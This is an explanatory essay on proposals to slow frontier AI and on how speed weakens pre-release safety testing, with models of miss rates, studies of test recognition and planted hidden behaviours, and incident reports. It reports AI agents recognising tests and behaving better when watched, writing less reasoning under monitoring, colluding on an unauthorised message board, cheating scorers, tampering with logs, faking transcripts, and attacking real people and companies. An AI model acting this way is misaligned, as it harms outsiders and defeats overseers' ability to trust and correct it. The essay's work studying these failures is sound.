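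The same columnist made a better point in the plan's favour. If frontier development stopped today, businesses would still need years to put existing models to use, and the economy could grow a great deal in the meantime. A pause would therefore probably do least harm to ordinary office automation and most to the medical breakthroughs that Bostrom and Amodei hope for, if those need much stronger models.

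The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that has worked on AI risk since the 2000s, is more pessimistic. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its Technical Governance Team considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. The team wants a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems, until researchers have justified confidence that they can resume without catastrophe, which might take decades.

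MIRI wants governments to start by building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. It argues that this should be uncontroversial even among people who doubt that AI will escape control, because governments could also use it against terrorism and other dangers. The proposal closely resembles what the *Pacing the Frontier* signers requested a year later, though most of them would presumably use the switch more gently.

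*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares the halt with three alternatives. It rates the danger of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium if countries restrain one another by threatening sabotage, and high under either light regulation or an American national project to win the race. It also acknowledges that a halt would be difficult to arrange, would delay the benefits of AI, and would carry a moderate risk of locking in a bad outcome, such as a permanent authoritarian regime. These ratings are the team's judgements, and someone who thinks alignment is easier would rate the options differently.

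Some people find Plan A too permissive. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project announcement, one critic argued that limits on large data centres won't help if researchers keep publishing better algorithms, since somebody may find one that can run on modest hardware. He wanted legal penalties for spreading such discoveries. One of the plan's defenders replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but he was open to a tougher approach if there were political will for it. He also conceded that "Plan S", an indefinite halt that the scenario sketches as an alternative, might be better than Plan A.

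Amodei's question about 2023, what people would do with the time, is also a good question for supporters of a halt lasting decades. One commenter suggested making humans more intelligent before they attempt superintelligence. Someone replied that raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least 40 years, even if everything went quickly. A halt that long would have to survive many changes of government to allow time for a technology that most people might not want.

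### Where the two positions part

| | Amodei | Lifland | *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much time safety needs | An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk | Many years | Possibly decades |
| Whether one country's slowdown is enough | Apparently it could make the risk very small, though he also wants talks with China | Probably not | No, the halt must be global |
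| What companies do meanwhile | Keep advancing, more slowly | Stop now, and resume only if talks fail | Stop once governments have the means to enforce it |

The top row of the table largely determines the others. A country that slows down alone gains only as much time as it has lead over its rivals. If America were two years ahead of China, it might just manage safety work that took two years, but if the work took ten, China would overtake it long before the work was done. Lifland says the American lead is nowhere near long enough. He infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would be enough, though he notes that Amodei never quite says so. In September, Amodei listed global coordination as the third step of his plan. He seems to regard an agreement with China as a valuable addition, while Lifland regards it as close to a requirement.

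Part of the disagreement over how many extra years are needed is about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent and research halves it every year. Two extra years would bring it down to 5 percent, but getting it below 0.1 percent would take nearly eight. So Amodei could be right that a year or two would help enormously, and Lifland could be right that high confidence needs many years. If research removed only a tenth of the risk each year, two years would reduce it from 20 percent to about 16, and Amodei's view would be much harder to defend.

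Whether companies may carry on in the meantime depends partly on timing. Slowing down adds less time the later it begins. If dangerous capabilities are two years away at the present speed, halving the speed adds two years. If they are six months away, halving it adds only six months. To gain two years, companies would then have to slow to a fifth of their present speed. A pause adds as much time as it lasts, whenever it begins. Since Amodei believes that AI is accelerating, he has more reason than most to worry about starting too late.

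Amodei's proposals so far look too weak to meet his own target of an extra year or two. One would have companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model for AI research. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that this would delay the full automation of that research by only about two months. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait considerably, and it is only one of several measures he proposes, but reaching his target would take something much stronger.

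If researchers learn most from the strongest models, as Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests, an immediate pause would leave them studying weaker models than they would otherwise have. That was a strong objection in 2023. It has less force now because, by Amodei's own account, current models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. If he is right, a pause should be productive for some time before researchers need a better model to study.

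Most advocates of a pause want China to pause too, so the most common objection, that China would gain ground, is partly aimed at a proposal few people make. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that PauseAI, one of the most uncompromising campaign groups, mainly asks for an international treaty that China would also have to sign. The objection applies more strongly to Lifland's plan, because America would stop before China had agreed to anything. America could start again, but that would protect it much less if Chinese companies had caught up by then.

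### If the agreement breaks

A long pause may also make its own failure more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares Plan A to stopping a fire at a city's gates, then filling the streets with structures made of dry tinder to help study the fire. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster, and the tinder is mostly computing power.

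Under Plan A, software progress pauses from about 2030 while companies keep adding chips. Total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement were broken in 2033, after two tenfold increases, an explosion would therefore be about 5² = 25 times faster than at the start of the pause. In 2040, after four tenfold increases, it would be about 5⁴ = 625 times faster. An explosion that would originally have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

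Know-how builds up as well. Companies are allowed to keep inventing algorithms if they publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A cheater could use all the forbidden algorithms at once. Meanwhile, more companies and countries acquire enough chips to try this, and each has reason to fear that another will do so first.

Plan A anticipates this and proposes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. America would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If one country cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

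Forethought doubts that inspectors could detect cheating quickly enough, since a delay of a few days might be fatal. The cheating country might also copy its models elsewhere before anyone destroyed the machines. Most of all, Forethought doubts that the other country would retaliate. If America cheated, China could strike and lose its own data centres in return, or it could keep them and join the race. To prevent rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Plan A works only if governments are willing to start such an exchange, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on their reluctance.

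How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without any agreement. Let p be the chance of catastrophe with no agreement, h the chance if the agreement holds, and k the chance if it breaks. The agreement reduces the overall risk only if its chance of breaking is below

(p − h) / (k − h).

Suppose that h is 2 percent. If p is 10 percent and k, the danger after an agreement breaks, is 50 percent, the agreement is worth making only if its chance of breaking is below about 17 percent. If p is 60 percent and k is 90 percent, the limit rises to about 66 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why Forethought thinks pessimists can largely ignore the tinder, and why people who put the risk at 10 percent need to take it into account.

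Forethought tentatively prefers to ban new chip production and let software advance slowly. Governments could always add chips later, whereas nobody would want to demolish expensive factories once they were built. But this approach has serious drawbacks. Developers with less computing power may have to rely on smaller models that reason in a form humans can't read, instead of large models that write out their reasoning in words. Software discoveries also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

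A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion favoured a similar version of Plan A and thought that tight limits on chips alone could provide 15 to 30 years of extra time. If chip production continued during a two-year software freeze, computing power would grow about 25-fold at the rate Plan A assumes for the early 2030s, making a later intelligence explosion nine or ten times faster. The kind of pacing Amodei proposes should leave fewer unused methods, because companies would keep using new software as they develop it.

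Forethought also worries that Plan A would help China nearly catch up in computing power and let it read everyone's algorithms. If the agreement then collapsed, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race. Forethought still sympathises with the plan, expecting it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

### Whether slowing protects the leaders

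Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants everyone to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei is very concerned about the risks and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

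The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, among the criticisms of the employees' letter. This could happen in at least two ways. Compulsory testing takes up a larger share of a small company's budget than a big one's. And if the leading companies agree on how fast anyone may advance, a newcomer with a better idea can't overtake them. Zuckerberg appeals to the same fear when he complains about a few institutions controlling superintelligence, though Meta is an established company.

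Whether a limit on the most capable models favours the leading company depends on what it caps. A cap on capability lets other companies catch up once the leader reaches it, whereas a cap on each company's rate of improvement preserves the lead. Exempting companies well behind the frontier would avoid most of the harm to newcomers, at least until they got close to it.

Some of what Amodei wants would be odd requests from someone seeking protection through regulation. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, and he insists that obeying AI regulations shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Companies that seek such protection usually want a single set of national rules and less liability.

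Critics also ask why the industry wants Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats Anthropic's answer that a pause by one company would only "change who the front-runner is". That may be true, but every company in a race can say it, including one that has no intention of slowing down. Smaller unilateral steps are a better test of sincerity. Amodei has committed Anthropic to try waiting 14 days before it uses new models for AI research. Lifland estimates that keeping to this wait throughout the fastest period of progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and calls that non-negligible.

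Karpf's remedy is stronger government. Amodei likens embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but bank supervisors get results because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators who are there at a company's invitation have no such power. Amodei's self-interest is a good reason not to let him set the pace, but it is irrelevant to whether the pace is too fast. The AI Futures Project and MIRI don't sell frontier models, and they want a much greater slowdown than he does.

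Plan A addresses the fear that a few companies will dominate by making them publish their algorithms and by spreading development across more firms and countries. Forethought's objection applies here too, because this openness increases the number of projects that could join a race if the agreement failed.

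## How speed changes what testing misses

A slower pace helps pre-release testing only if testers catch more misaligned systems when they have more time. Some faults turn up if testers keep looking, but others stay hidden however long the same tests run, and extra time helps with those only if somebody invents a better test.

Haste can make testing miss a larger share of misaligned systems. A company that brings a launch forward gives its testers fewer days with the model. If companies release more models without hiring more testers, each model gets less of the testers' time. When models improve quickly, testers have to rely on methods they designed for weaker ones. And a company in a hurry may keep patching whatever a test reveals and rerunning the test until the model passes.

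### Half the time per system

Take the earlier example, in which developers test 20 systems a year, a tenth of them are misaligned, and testing misses a fifth of those. Suppose that each extra hour of testing catches the same fraction of the misaligned systems that have escaped so far. Misses then fall exponentially with time:

m = e^(−kt)

Here t is the testing time per system, scaled so that the present amount is 1, and k measures how productive the testing is. Since m is now 0.2, k is about 1.6.

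If developers double the number of systems to 40 and total tester-hours stay the same, each system gets half the testing time. The miss rate rises to the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45. The number of undetected misaligned systems more than quadruples, from 0.4 a year to 1.8, and their share of releases rises from 2.4 to 5.2 percent.

Extra testing time has an equally large effect in this model. If developers keep to 20 systems and test each one for twice as long, the miss rate falls to 0.2² = 0.04, and the number of undetected systems drops by 80 percent. If testing really worked like this, the reduction in risk would be well worth the delay.

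### The floor under the miss rate

The exponential curve assumes that a patient enough tester would find everything. Suppose instead that 15 percent of misaligned systems are undetectable by any amount of the same testing, perhaps because they misbehave only in circumstances that the tests never create. The formula becomes

m = 0.15 + 0.85 × e^(−kt)

with a larger k, about 2.8, so that m is still 0.2 at the present amount of time. The two versions look identical today and behave very differently when the time changes.

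| Testing time per system | Miss rate if testers could find every fault | Miss rate if 15 percent are undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Present | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Double | 0.04 | 0.153 |
| Four times | 0.002 | 0.150 |

With the floor, doubling the time per system cuts undetected systems by 23.5 percent instead of 80, and quadrupling it achieves almost nothing more.

Much of the argument about slowing down depends on how high this floor is. If it is close to zero, each extra month of testing is worth a lot. If most of what testers miss is undetectable by their methods, longer testing mainly delays sound systems, and the money would do more good in research on new kinds of test. Even if a company knew its current miss rate, it couldn't tell which case it was in, because that rate is the same in both columns of the table. Somebody would have to measure how the rate changes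 as testers get more time.

Even with this floor, halving the testing time raises the miss rate from 0.20 to 0.36, because testers who hurry miss faults they now catch. Someone could reasonably oppose shorter testing windows and still expect longer ones to help less than hoped.

### What a clean record can rule out

Testers may miss a fault they are able to detect because it doesn't occur during their tests. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each run, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

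After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or one in 1,000, so testers can't rule out a rate slightly below that. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, they would need 30,000 clean runs.

It is easy to complete 30,000 runs when each is a short question, but much harder when each is a programming job that takes hours. If a team can finish 100 such jobs a day, it completes 500 in five days, and if all are clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.6 percent. Lowering that limit to about 0.14 percent would take three weeks, and reaching 0.01 percent would take 300 days. A shorter testing window therefore weakens the evidence most for long, independent tasks, where Anthropic's staff acknowledged that their automated audit of Mythos 5.1 had thin coverage.

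The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. A thousand near-copies of one scenario count as far fewer than a thousand independent runs, and if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use, the limit applies only to tests.

### Patching until the model passes

A failed test ought to send developers back to find the cause. When they have a launch date to meet, they may instead adjust the model until the symptom disappears, and submit it again. If the fault remains and each attempt gives a misaligned system a fresh 20 percent chance of passing, the chance that it passes within five attempts is

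1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

In the example, about 1.3 misaligned systems a year would pass testing instead of 0.4. Nearly all the sound systems would also pass, so it would look to the company as if every system passes eventually, and about 7 percent of its releases would be misaligned.

A faulty model can pass a retest by luck, though a perfectly repeatable test would catch the same unrepaired fault each time. A model can also pass because a patch taught it to handle the test's particular scenarios without fixing the fault. Testers can guard against both problems by keeping some scenarios secret for the retest, but they need time to write them.

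### The price of a stricter test

Testers who can't have more time could demand cleaner results instead. Imagine that they give every system a suspicion score and hold back any that scores above a cutoff. Sound systems tend to score low and misaligned ones high, but the two groups overlap. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the earlier miss rate of 20 percent and false alarm rate of 10 percent determine how far apart the curves are. Lowering the cutoff then gives these combinations for 20 systems a year:

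| Miss rate | False alarm rate | Misaligned systems released | Sound systems held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.1 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 58% | 0.02 | 10.4 |

In the earlier example, testers delayed nine sound systems for each additional misaligned system they stopped. That number rises to about 21 when the miss rate goes from 10 percent to 5, and to about 60 when it goes from 5 percent to 1. At a 1 percent miss rate, testers are holding back most of the sound systems, and a developer would be tempted to ignore the testers.

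Shorter testing produces less evidence, which moves the curves closer together. If the score is an average of many independent observations, halving the testing time reduces the distance between the curves by a factor of √2. Testers could still keep the miss rate at 20 percent, but only by letting false alarms rise from 10 percent to about 25 percent. A company that rushed testing but held to that miss rate would therefore have more products delayed by false alarms.

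The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made this kind of trade when it built an automated detector for models that cheat on its evaluations. Its researchers revised the detector several times to reduce false positives, then checked it against manually identified examples of cheating. Because the detector may still miss some cases, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. Lower bounds are sensible for reporting research, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how many cases the detector missed.

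### Less access to harder models

Evidence about real testing windows is mostly anecdotal, and it comes from people with an interest in longer ones. Testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks. Axios also reports that several outside teams often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. They reach the cap quickly and can't complete large evaluations before release. Under the rule of three, a usage cap weakens the results in the same way as a shorter deadline, because both reduce n, the number of tests.

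Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, so that evaluators "have to stay on their good side". This makes it hard for them to insist on another two weeks of testing.

Testers also need more time to get the same result. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The models had improved, but a testing period that was long enough for the older generation could be too short for the newer one. Suppose the average search used to take 10 minutes and now takes 400. Under the exponential model, a team with eight hours would almost certainly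 have found the old jailbreak but would miss the new one about 30 percent of the time. Jailbreaks are weaknesses in safeguards, not misalignment, but testers search for both in much the same way.

Other tests have become too easy. Amin Karbasi, a chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking", because models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the scores hardly distinguish them. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of one such test, using serious unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that information about a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. These tests measure ability, but easy tasks are a problem for alignment testing too, because a model that cuts corners only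 on difficult jobs will look honest if every job is easy.

Tests of dangerous abilities can themselves be dangerous. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its hacking evaluations acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of the runs. The pause took time that the institute could have spent on new models. The tighter controls may also have a lasting drawback, because the agents originally had internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and a more closed environment is safer but less realistic.

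### How many models need testing

Whether testers fall behind depends partly on which models they try to cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various thresholds of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It projects how much compute companies will have, estimates how much of it will go into training released models, and divides that amount among large and small models in the proportions found in data from 2017 to 2023.

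| Models released | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ operations | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The medians imply an average of about 37 new models a year above the lower threshold, with the number rising each year. If testers cover only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the number of models to test each year is steadier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for that group is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35.

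Public testers might be able to test the smaller group. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, or about 15 a year, though many of those studies assessed skills such as hacking and biology rather than searching fully for misalignment. Covering every model above 10²⁵ operations would take well over twice as many studies. With a fixed staff, m would then rise as in the 40-system example.

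The forecast probably understates the testing work. Its data include only notable models, so its medians are closer to lower bounds, especially for models far below the frontier. It also leaves out versions that other companies modify and the training snapshots that developers ought to test before using a model internally. Anthropic's three releases between 1 September and 9 November suggest a faster pace near the frontier than 14 to 16 a year across the industry, although a new release does not always involve a new large training run. But testers can reuse much of their work on closely related models, so their hours may grow more slowly than the number of models.

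### When models recognise a test

Test recognition, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, is the most obvious reason to expect some misaligned models to pass however much they are tested. A misaligned model that recognised every test and behaved well in all of them would pass 3,000 runs as easily as 30.

Models are good at telling tests from real use, and they are getting better. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records of AI conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family of closed models the newest did best.

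The scores depend on details of the method. Questions that bring out one model's ability may work poorly on another, so Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each. They also found that 11 percent of the variation in the ratings came from which model had produced the transcript. Every model they compared rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. More importantly, the researchers asked the models to look for tests, so the scores measure how well models can spot tests when asked, not how often they look for them unprompted or act on what they find.

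The ability to recognize tests seems to come less from size than from the training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers a wide range of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The best, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese Qwen family, scored 0.714, below a human score of 0.819 in earlier research. Training models to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17 to their scores, about as much as making them ten times larger or more. If training matters more than size, developers can't easily avoid test recognition by keeping their models small. Open models are also catching up. Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (June 2026) that Chinese models had gone from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level in a few months.

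The newest models often themselves raise the possibility that they are being tested. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told a monitor was watching, which leaves testers less evidence for judging whether a model suspects a test.

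These findings come from a wider study of how easily people can oversee AI. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight, including pre-release audits, might degrade. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in pre-release tests. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

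#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. To find out how often suspicion affects behavior, Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, an omission that cheema (2026) criticizes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, nobody can use the 43 percent figure to correct the audit's results.

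One small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut planted in it, sometimes adding a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the line and in 7 percent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 percent. A tester who saw only the 7 percent figure would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating on this task almost fivefold. Peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the main comparison covers a single task.

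OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction when it compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Naming the right purpose moved the results in one direction, and naming a wrong one moved them in the other.

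These results are compatible because recognising a test can cause false alarms as well as misses. The line in peralice's experiment revealed both that there was a test and that it was about behaviour, which is close to naming its purpose. A model that correctly identifies the purpose can produce the behaviour the testers want. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill may push past a restriction to finish the task, or treat its actions in a simulation as having no consequences. In OpenAI's comparison, test recognition seems to have made the models look worse than they are, but as models get better at identifying what a test is for, the error should shift towards making them look better than they are.

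Clean test runs are also weaker evidence when a model behaves well because it recognises the test. Suppose a model suppresses a fault whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96 percent of runs. AISI's figure doesn't imply this, since a model can consider the possibility of a test without hiding anything. Under that assumption, only 120 of 3,000 clean runs would provide any information about the fault, and the upper limit on the failure rate in real use would be 2.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If the model suspected a test in every run, more runs would add no information.

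More time with a model that can recognise tests helps only if testers use it to build scenarios the model doesn't recognise. How fast models improve compared with the tests matters more. A company could double every testing window and still fall behind if each new model recognised tests that the last one hadn't. Test recognition is therefore a better reason to slow the growth of capabilities than to delay each release.

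### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can't count the real faults that testing misses, but they can plant a fault and see whether auditors find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They gave some models sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others documents that described it. Then they trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

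The auditor was also an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model until it had generated 25,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, and then submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model and set of tools, with these overall results:

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
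| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model writing varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model writing prompts that made the target produce the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writing the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Records from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushed the target's internal signals towards honesty | 22.3% |

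Even with the best tool, the auditor missed the planted behaviour 42 percent of the time. It also had advantages that real auditors lack, since it knew there was something to find and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Every model had a planted behaviour, so these success rates don't show how often the auditor would have accused a sound one. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger auditor with a larger budget would probably do better. The main comparison gives every auditor the same budget, so it shows the value of better tools but not of more time.

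How the researchers trained the models mattered as much as the tools. The best tool found the behaviour more than 80 percent of the time in models that had learned it from documents. The tools helped much less with models that had learned it from sample conversations, and most of that benefit disappeared when the researchers used the stronger of two methods for teaching models not to confess.

That method closely resembles a bad patch. The researchers ran automated attacks to extract confessions, then trained the models to stop giving those answers. Confessions became much rarer, but the models still displayed the hidden behaviours more strongly than a model that had never learned them. A hurried developer who trains away every alarming answer could do the same by accident and end up with a model that is just as misaligned and harder to audit.

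The results also suggest that auditors should vary their methods before spending more time on any one. Ordinary chat uncovered excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64 audits, and adding Petri's records raised that to 41. For a hidden concern about animal welfare, chat succeeded in 60 of 64 audits, and adding the records lowered that to 37. If separate audits were independent, two rounds of chat would find the deference about 46 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for one round with the records. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the records take extra computing power to produce, but it shows that a fault that is hard to find with one method can be fairly easy to find with another.

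### What automated testing can win back

Automated auditors can increase tester-hours far faster than companies can hire people. They can work in parallel, read transcripts that nobody would have time for, and start on each training snapshot as soon as it exists. If a shortage of hours were the only problem, they could more than make up for a faster pace. In the example with 40 systems a year, four times the original tester-hours would give each system twice the original time. Without a floor, undetected systems would fall to 0.16 a year, below the original 0.4.

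If 15 percent of misaligned systems are undetectable, the same testing effort lets about 0.61 misaligned systems through a year. More testing of that kind could not bring the number back to 0.4, because 15 percent of four misaligned systems a year is already 0.6. To release twice as many systems without letting more misaligned ones through, developers would have to reduce the undetectable share to below 10 percent.

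Automation has practical limits too. Running a hundred copies of a week-long task at once still takes a week. Automated tests also use a lot of computing power, and adding agents doesn't raise the cap on a connection that testers share. Auditing agents also don't always use their tools well. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced useful clues on their own often failed to help the agent, because it underused them, couldn't separate the clues from the noise, or drew the wrong conclusion.

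Automation may be most useful for making tests that models don't recognise. Li and colleagues built their benchmark partly so that testers could measure how easily models spot a particular evaluation, and replace the obvious ones. Realistic tests are hard to make, however. One proposed method is to have models rewrite the last few replies in real conversations, but when Li and colleagues tried this, signs of which model had produced the original remained. Other researchers have found internal signals associated with test recognition and shown that altering them changes how safely a model behaves. Testers could compare a model's behaviour with and without the signal suppressed, but they would need access to the model's internal workings, which a shared, capped connection doesn't provide.

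## What has got past testing, and how harm grows with the number

Researchers can measure how often an auditor fails by planting faults, but they can learn the consequences only from real incidents. In some incidents, a fault passed testing and was discovered after release, which is a miss in the sense used so far. In others, a model acted against outsiders during testing, so withholding its release would not have protected them.

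### Faults found after release

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. Users quickly noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. A few expert testers had thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released it. The company later acknowledged that such a model could encourage risky behaviour and emotional dependence, but it did not estimate the harm.

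None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, so running them for longer would not have caught this fault. The case does support learning from release. The fault was easy to notice, and OpenAI controlled every copy, so it could start replacing the model within days.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and outsiders needed weeks to find a more serious fault in it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious run, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

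This activity began on 25 July. The institute noticed it on the 28th, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They found no resulting harm, but admitted that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that only human vigilance had stopped them. Customers never had the model in this configuration, so the exercise provides little evidence about how often the model would have attacked anyone in ordinary use.

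The agent had described the people it was attacking as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much that mattered by recreating the situation without internet access and editing the model's notes on its earlier work. As they added evidence that the maintainer was a real bystander, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 such additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

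A tester who had only interviewed Mythos 5 about this situation would probably have passed it. Six of the seven models in the experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they gave the right answer when asked directly. Testers therefore have to watch models do long tasks, which takes much more time than asking questions.

### Harm done during testing

The break-in at Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei happened during one of OpenAI's own hacking tests. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000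 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that 700 took part in the attack.

Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Investigators also found that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were fake in some way, according to noze. Testers rely on transcripts to decide whether a run was clean, so agents that falsify them can pass tests they should have failed.

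Some of the incidents that Anthropic found in its own records harmed outsiders. In four cases, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a real security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading users' data in bulk and deleting records.

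Anthropic disclosed three of these cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August its staff realised the search had missed some transcripts, and found a fourth break-in, from January, among them. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic had been testing its models regularly throughout this period, and the evidence of the January break-in was in its files for seven months before staff found it.

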